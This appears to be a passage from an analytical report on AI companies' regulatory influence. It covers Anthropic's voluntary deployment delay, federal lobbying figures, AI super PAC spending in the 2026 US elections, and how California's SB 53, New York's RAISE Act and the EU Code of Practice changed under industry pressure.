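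Congress had adopted no such law for Anthropic to anticipate, so the company's voluntary measures are not anticipatory compliance in the strict sense. But Amodei presents them as actions "towards these principles", so the company is partly following the rule it hopes to get. The measures also help Anthropic argue for that rule. A chief executive who asks for a mandatory delay while training at full speed looks like a hypocrite, but accepting a delay first can show that a company survives it. The measures can serve both purposes, because they convince people only if they place some burden on the company. So far that burden is much lighter than the law's would be. The 14-day wait is between a sixth and a quarter as long as the proposed one, and Anthropic can stop observing it at any time. If Congress passes nothing and the company still observes the wait in a few years, persuasion will look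 like a less complete explanation.

Voluntary delay could also make the law harder to pass. Sacks had told the companies to slow down and ask for nothing in return, and each voluntary delay makes that position easier to defend. Malhotra and colleagues found that activists' support for a strict rule fell most when a whole industry had acted voluntarily. If the other frontier developers copied Anthropic's delay, the next few months might be safer, but Amodei could find it harder to convince Congress that a law was necessary.

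## Lobbying, campaign money and the drafting of AI rules

Amodei's essays were an open attempt to shape a law. Companies make most such attempts less publicly, through letters to agencies, meetings with officials and donations to political groups. American law requires them to disclose some of this activity, so it is easier to see how hard AI companies tried to change the coming rules than how well they prepared for them. It is harder to tell whether their attempts worked.

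### Influence on a draft rule

Before a US agency issues a rule, it normally has to publish a draft and consider public comments on it. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee compared almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules with the changes that agencies then made. Agencies tended to change their rules in the direction businesses had asked for, more so when businesses supplied a larger share of the comments. Other commenters had no such influence. These were everyday rules that drew little outside attention, so the result may not carry over to AI rules, which draw far more.

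Later research gives a more mixed picture. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Love on 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. Agencies made no change to the binding text in about two-thirds of the places where they cited a comment. Love argues that agencies cite comments partly to build a record they can defend in court, so a company's name in the final document doesn't prove that the agency made the change it wanted.

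In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 policy experts about how industry might capture AI regulation. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing what problems officials think about. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, such as lobbying, and nine mentioned information management, in which companies control what officials learn. These interviews show what the experts worry about, but they don't measure how often capture happens.

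Tran and colleagues tested whether companies overwhelm officials with technical literature. They collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, then used language models to extract the sources each comment cited. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. Civil society groups and universities cited more than twice as many at the same length, and universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. If companies were overwhelming officials with literature, they should have cited more than the other groups.

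The researchers found little sign that comments alone let industry control what regulators know. But they did not compare the comments with what agencies did next, and a company can also make its case in a private meeting. Trade associations, which often speak for the same companies, cited laws at more than three times the rate of individual businesses. Tran and colleagues suspect that companies write informally and leave the legal case to their associations.

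### Disclosed lobbying

Companies report quarterly on their US federal lobbying spending. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) gives the figures for the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, and Quartz (2026) gives those for the following quarter.

| Quarter | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| January to March 2025 | $360,000 | $560,000 |
| January to March 2026 | $1.6 million | $1.0 million |
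| April to June 2026 | $1.97 million | $1.2 million |

POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying from July to September, 61% more than a year earlier and 23% more than in the previous quarter. The 23% increase implies that they spent about $6.1 million from April to June. But adding the table's figures to the $1.25 million that Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) reports for Nvidia gives only $4.4 million. POGO may have counted fees that outside lobbying firms report separately, but spending rose on either count.

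Older technology companies still spend more. Meta spent $7.1 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 and $5.9 million in the third, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), though these figures include lobbying on children's safety, competition and other issues. Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI* counts more than 3,500 people who lobbied on AI in 2025, many of them for hospitals, banks and manufacturers rather than AI developers. Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026).

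Coming safety rules may not explain all of this lobbying. *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic's lobbyists worked on export controls and cybersecurity as well as safety standards. Both developers were also growing very quickly anyway. The disclosure forms list subjects but not positions, so readers can't tell whether money was spent seeking stricter or weaker rules. Federal forms also omit lobbying in Sacramento, Albany and Brussels, where legislators wrote the rules that now bind frontier developers.

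### Money in the 2026 elections

Election spending is better evidence of what the donors wanted. Most of it went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Two networks of super PACs dominated the spending, and they disagreed about regulation.

Leading the Future started in August 2025 and supports light regulation under a single national law that overrides state laws. According to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026), the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among its largest donors. Public First started a few months later to oppose it and supports stronger safeguards. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) names Anthropic as the only disclosed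 donor to Public First's parent nonprofit, Public First Action, which does not have to reveal its donors.

Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic has stipulated that its money to the nonprofit must not go to elections, though Amodei personally gave the network $1 million. The stipulation matters less than it seems to, because a gift that pays for a group's research and staff leaves it more of its other money for campaigns.

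Both networks supported Democrats and Republicans. Public First Action announced $15 million for a dozen Republican members of Congress, and its advertisements in the Florida governor's race praised a candidate for apparently opposing federal preemption, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). Smaller groups also began spending in 2026. Guardrails Alliance, which union members and AI safety researchers support, had spent $1.2 million by mid-October against candidates whom Leading the Future favored. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports that Meta also funded super PACs in Texas and California. Totals for congressional races leave out money spent on state races.

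The networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier AI. In June he ran in the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Fortune (2026) also counts other groups that favor regulation, which raises the spending for him to $19 million and the total for both sides to $27 million. Sledge counts only the two networks and finds a total of $21.3 million in federal records.

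Opponents of regulation defeated Bores, who had written a law they disliked, but the winner also supported regulation. Micah Lasher, who won with 39% of the vote, had campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation", according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). In his victory speech, Lasher told the AI companies that he would not take his cues from either of them.

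After that race the networks grew cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future's largest spending in such a race supported a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Stan puts the amount at $4.8 million, while White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counts nearly $4.1 million. Public First had mixed results. It spent $960,000 in an Alabama primary on a Republican who lost in November, and $600,000 against a Republican congressman in Colorado, who lost to the sponsor of that state's AI law.

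Published totals for AI's election money range from $44 million to $250 million because they count different things. The lowest comes from a CNBC analysis reproduced in *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The highest includes money from cryptocurrency companies, which *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts at $170 million. *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026), a critical report by an advocacy group, adds up donations, much of which the recipients had not spent.

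| Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $44 million | Spending by the two largest AI networks to the end of June | Office of Rep. Ted Lieu |
| $50.7 million | Spending by the same networks in primaries | Sledge |
| $79 million | Spending by all AI super PACs on 68 congressional seats | Stan |
| Over $180 million | Donations by AI companies, executives and investors | Campaign Legal Center |
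| Over $200 million | Money that the two networks said they had raised by July | Office of Rep. Ted Lieu |
| $250 million | Spending by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together | White |

The best figure for what AI companies and their investors spent on congressional races is $79 million. Announced fundraising is less reliable. By February, Leading the Future said it had raised more than $125 million, but in July White's tracker, Citation Needed, listed $75.8 million from the official filings of the group's three committees. Hashim and Irwin report that Brockman later withdrew a $25 million donation after OpenAI staff objected. The network raised nothing between July and September and ended the campaign with just over $20 million.

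The results are weak evidence of whether voters want AI regulated. Curi (2026) observes in *Three questions that will define AI's political power* that advertisements from both networks largely avoided the subject of AI. Much of the money also went to candidates who were sure to win. White regards this practice, in the case of cryptocurrency, as a way to reward loyalty and improve a group's record. Such spending is aimed at politicians. A legislator who saw $8 million spent against Bores may hesitate to sponsor a similar bill, and there would be no record of a bill that was never written.

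### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Comparing a draft with the final text is a more direct way to look for influence. If the text moved toward what companies had asked for, the companies may have caused the change, although it might have happened without them.

California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. It would also have required the audits and shutdown capability that SB 53 later left out.

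OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, California's bill on catastrophic risks from AI. OpenAI argued that the federal government, not the states, should regulate such risks. Anthropic asked for amendments instead. In July 2024 it proposed that California drop a planned new regulator and punish developers mainly after harm occurred, rather than for inadequate precautions. In August legislators removed the regulator and narrowed the Attorney General's power to sue before any harm. Anthropic then wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it was not certain.

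Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In his veto message, he objected that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that its requirements did not depend on whether a model was used in a risky setting. Besides companies, several Democratic members of Congress from California, including Nancy Pelosi, had spoken against the bill, as had some academics, who feared it would harm open research.

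A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also applies to the largest models regardless of where they are used, so his stated objections cannot explain why he accepted one bill and rejected the other. The bills differed mainly in the burden they placed on developers, which had been the industry's complaint. Between the two decisions, experts Newsom had appointed recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, all of which SB 53 adopted. Their report could explain the bill's general design but not the late cuts to the penalty or the dropped audits, since the experts had also seen value in outside verification and the legislature's analysts attributed changes to the opposition's concerns.

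### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to sign it, veto it or negotiate changes. Technology trade groups opposed the bill and objected to a second set of state rules alongside California's. In November, the super PAC Leading the Future announced that its first target would be Assembly member Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor. Press reports said that Hochul first proposed replacing almost the whole text with that of California's law. She signed the act in December on condition that the legislature amend it, and the legislature did so in 2026.

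| | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which developers are covered | Those that spent over $100 million on computing power for training | Heaviest duties above $500 million in revenue | Heaviest duties above $500 million in revenue |
| Ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting a safety incident | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
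| Highest penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation |

Industry got most of what it wanted, including a penalty a tenth as large. The sponsors kept the shorter reporting deadline and gained a new office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

But Hochul had her own reasons to move toward California's text. California had enacted SB 53 after New York's legislature voted, which gave her a ready model, and matching it would spare companies from preparing two sets of documents. President Trump had also signed an order against state AI laws about a week before she acted, and a state that copied California would not have to defend its law alone. These reasons are enough to explain the move, but they don't rule out lobbying, because companies had pressed for New York to match California. There is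 no public evidence that the campaign against Bores influenced Hochul. The amended law applies from 1 January 2027.

### The drafts of the European Code

Independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote three public drafts of the Code of Practice between November 2024 and March 2025, and nearly 1,000 participants commented. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained in April 2025 that developers had their own workshops with the drafters, while most other participants could only join crowded online meetings and submit written comments.

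Early drafts of the Code would have required every developer of the most capable models to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination. The third draft moved it to a list of further risks to consider, and the final Code's compulsory list has four entries: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers had wanted a shorter list, and members of the European Parliament protested against the change. But a drafter could have made the same change without lobbying, because discrimination often depends on how a customer uses a model, while the knowledge to make a weapon is in the model itself.

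Industry also lost on third-party testing. In February 2025 Google's head of global affairs criticized the drafts for requiring it, though Google later signed the Code. The final version still requires independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find anyone qualified. Those exceptions are significant, but the requirement goes well beyond SB 53, which only requires developers to report how far outsiders took part.

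### Stopping the clock on high-risk systems

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and the developer Mistral, asked the Commission to "stop the clock" on the AI Act for two years. They wanted the pause to cover both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. A Commission spokesman answered that there would be no pause or grace period. Four months later the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, and a delay of 12 or 16 months became law in 2026.

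The late technical standards are enough to explain much of what looks like a straightforward victory for lobbying. The European standards bodies had been due to finish them in 2025 and were far behind. Without them, a company making hiring software would have had to guess what counted as adequate testing. Some national governments also wanted a delay, and Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose report on European competitiveness had shaped the Commission's plans, called for one in September.

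Companies had asked for the same pause in the rules for general-purpose models, and American officials had pressed Europe to go easy on American technology companies. The Code was late too, but it was finished before the duties began, and the Commission kept to the date. This suggests that companies could not get a delay just by asking and needed a practical problem to point to. But legislators could have kept the old dates and told regulators to be lenient until the standards were ready, so lobbying may have influenced which remedy they chose.

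### Federal preemption

A federal law could override both California's and New York's laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and a second attempt to override state AI laws failed that December. NOTUS attributes the two failures to opposition in both parties. Trump then signed the executive order that preceded Hochul's decision. In it, he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration found onerous. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 began to apply three weeks later as planned.

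In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to pass a law overriding state AI laws, but Congress had not done so by early December. Cameron (2026), in *The billionaires who spent, won and lost the most at the midterms*, reports that Democrats won both the House and the Senate. They take control in January. Even before the vote, Hashim and Irwin judged that overriding state laws without an equivalent federal standard had become politically untenable. A deal is still possible in which states lose their power over frontier models and companies accept real federal duties in return.

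In the autumn of 2025, the prospect of preemption gave developers a reason to delay preparing for SB 53, as the chance of repeal does in the formal models, though most had little left to prepare.

### Whether lobbying replaces safety work

Frontier developers' lobbying is unlikely to leave their safety teams short of money, although critics sometimes suggest that companies spend on lobbyists what they should spend on safety. OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $3.17 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, and Campaign Legal Center values each company at close to $1 trillion. Lobbying could also compete with safety for executives' attention, which is scarcer than money, but there is no record of how executives divide it.

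Comparing companies does not support the claim either. Anthropic has spent more on lobbying than OpenAI in 2026, and Stelling and colleagues gave those two the highest scores of any developer for their safety frameworks. This is weak evidence because there are so few companies, and a developer that takes regulation seriously may do more of both lobbying and safety work. Still, it fits the experience of Basel III, where the banks that objected most to the coming rule also started complying early.

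Lobbying can also replace safety work by removing the duty to do it. When California's legislators dropped compulsory audits from SB 53, they spared every large developer a yearly audit from 2030, whether or not it had lobbied for the change. The state's 2026 audit law may restore part of the requirement. The saving comes years after the lobbying, so a comparison of one year's budgets would miss it. To measure it, a researcher would need to know which audits developers would have paid for under the stricter bill and which they now commission voluntarily.

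### Whether supporters of regulation want protection from rivals

Critics accuse Anthropic of promoting policies that would benefit its business, according to White's tracker. White has said that the election spending "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic", according to Michigan Public. The accusation is plausible in general, since under Lyon and Maxwell's work on voluntary action, a company can welcome a rule because the rule raises its rivals' costs.

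How well it fits depends on the rival. Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act does much to keep small companies out, because both reserve their heaviest duties for large developers such as Anthropic. A lower threshold for those duties would weaken this defense, which is why Sacks focused on the threshold in the draft bill he attributed to Anthropic.

A law modeled on the safety frameworks that Anthropic and OpenAI already had costs them less than it costs a large rival that started later, such as xAI. This advantage is small when the main expense is writing documents. Export controls, on which Anthropic also lobbied, could help it much more because they limit its Chinese competitors' access to advanced chips. Anthropic defends the controls on national security grounds, and they would have the same commercial effect whether or not that was its real reason.

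Opponents of regulation have commercial interests too. Andreessen and Horowitz invest in AI companies that would have to comply with state laws, and Brockman runs one of them. If a financial interest were enough to discredit a position, it would discredit both networks. Carpenter, a political scientist whom Tran and colleagues cite, argues that a rule that matches one group's preferences is not by itself proof of capture. One would also have to show that the group's pressure produced the rule and that a different rule would have been better for the public. Of these cases, the cut in SB 53's penalties comes closest to meeting this standard, because the legislature gave opponents' concerns as a reason for narrowing the bill, and a smaller fine offers the public no benefit that a larger one would not.

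Developers reply, with some justification, that officials cannot write workable rules without them. The companies are the first to learn how their models behave, and they know what a test costs and how often its results are unclear. The AI Office has only a small staff to find these things out. A legislator who refused to meet developers would probably write thresholds that engineers could not measure. Many of the companies' objections to early drafts were about practical problems like this, and accepting them can improve a law.

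The same knowledge gives developers an advantage that officials can't easily check. In 2024 ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* described companies offering to explain the technology to lawmakers, and reported that lawmakers and lobbyists attributed the lack of movement on AI legislation to this campaign. The explanations may have been accurate, but an official who hears that a test is impractical needs someone independent to ask. Tran and colleagues found that businesses cite fewer sources in their written comments than universities or civil society groups do. Compulsory outside audits would have regularly given California independent information, but the state gave them up in SB 53, partly to satisfy developers.
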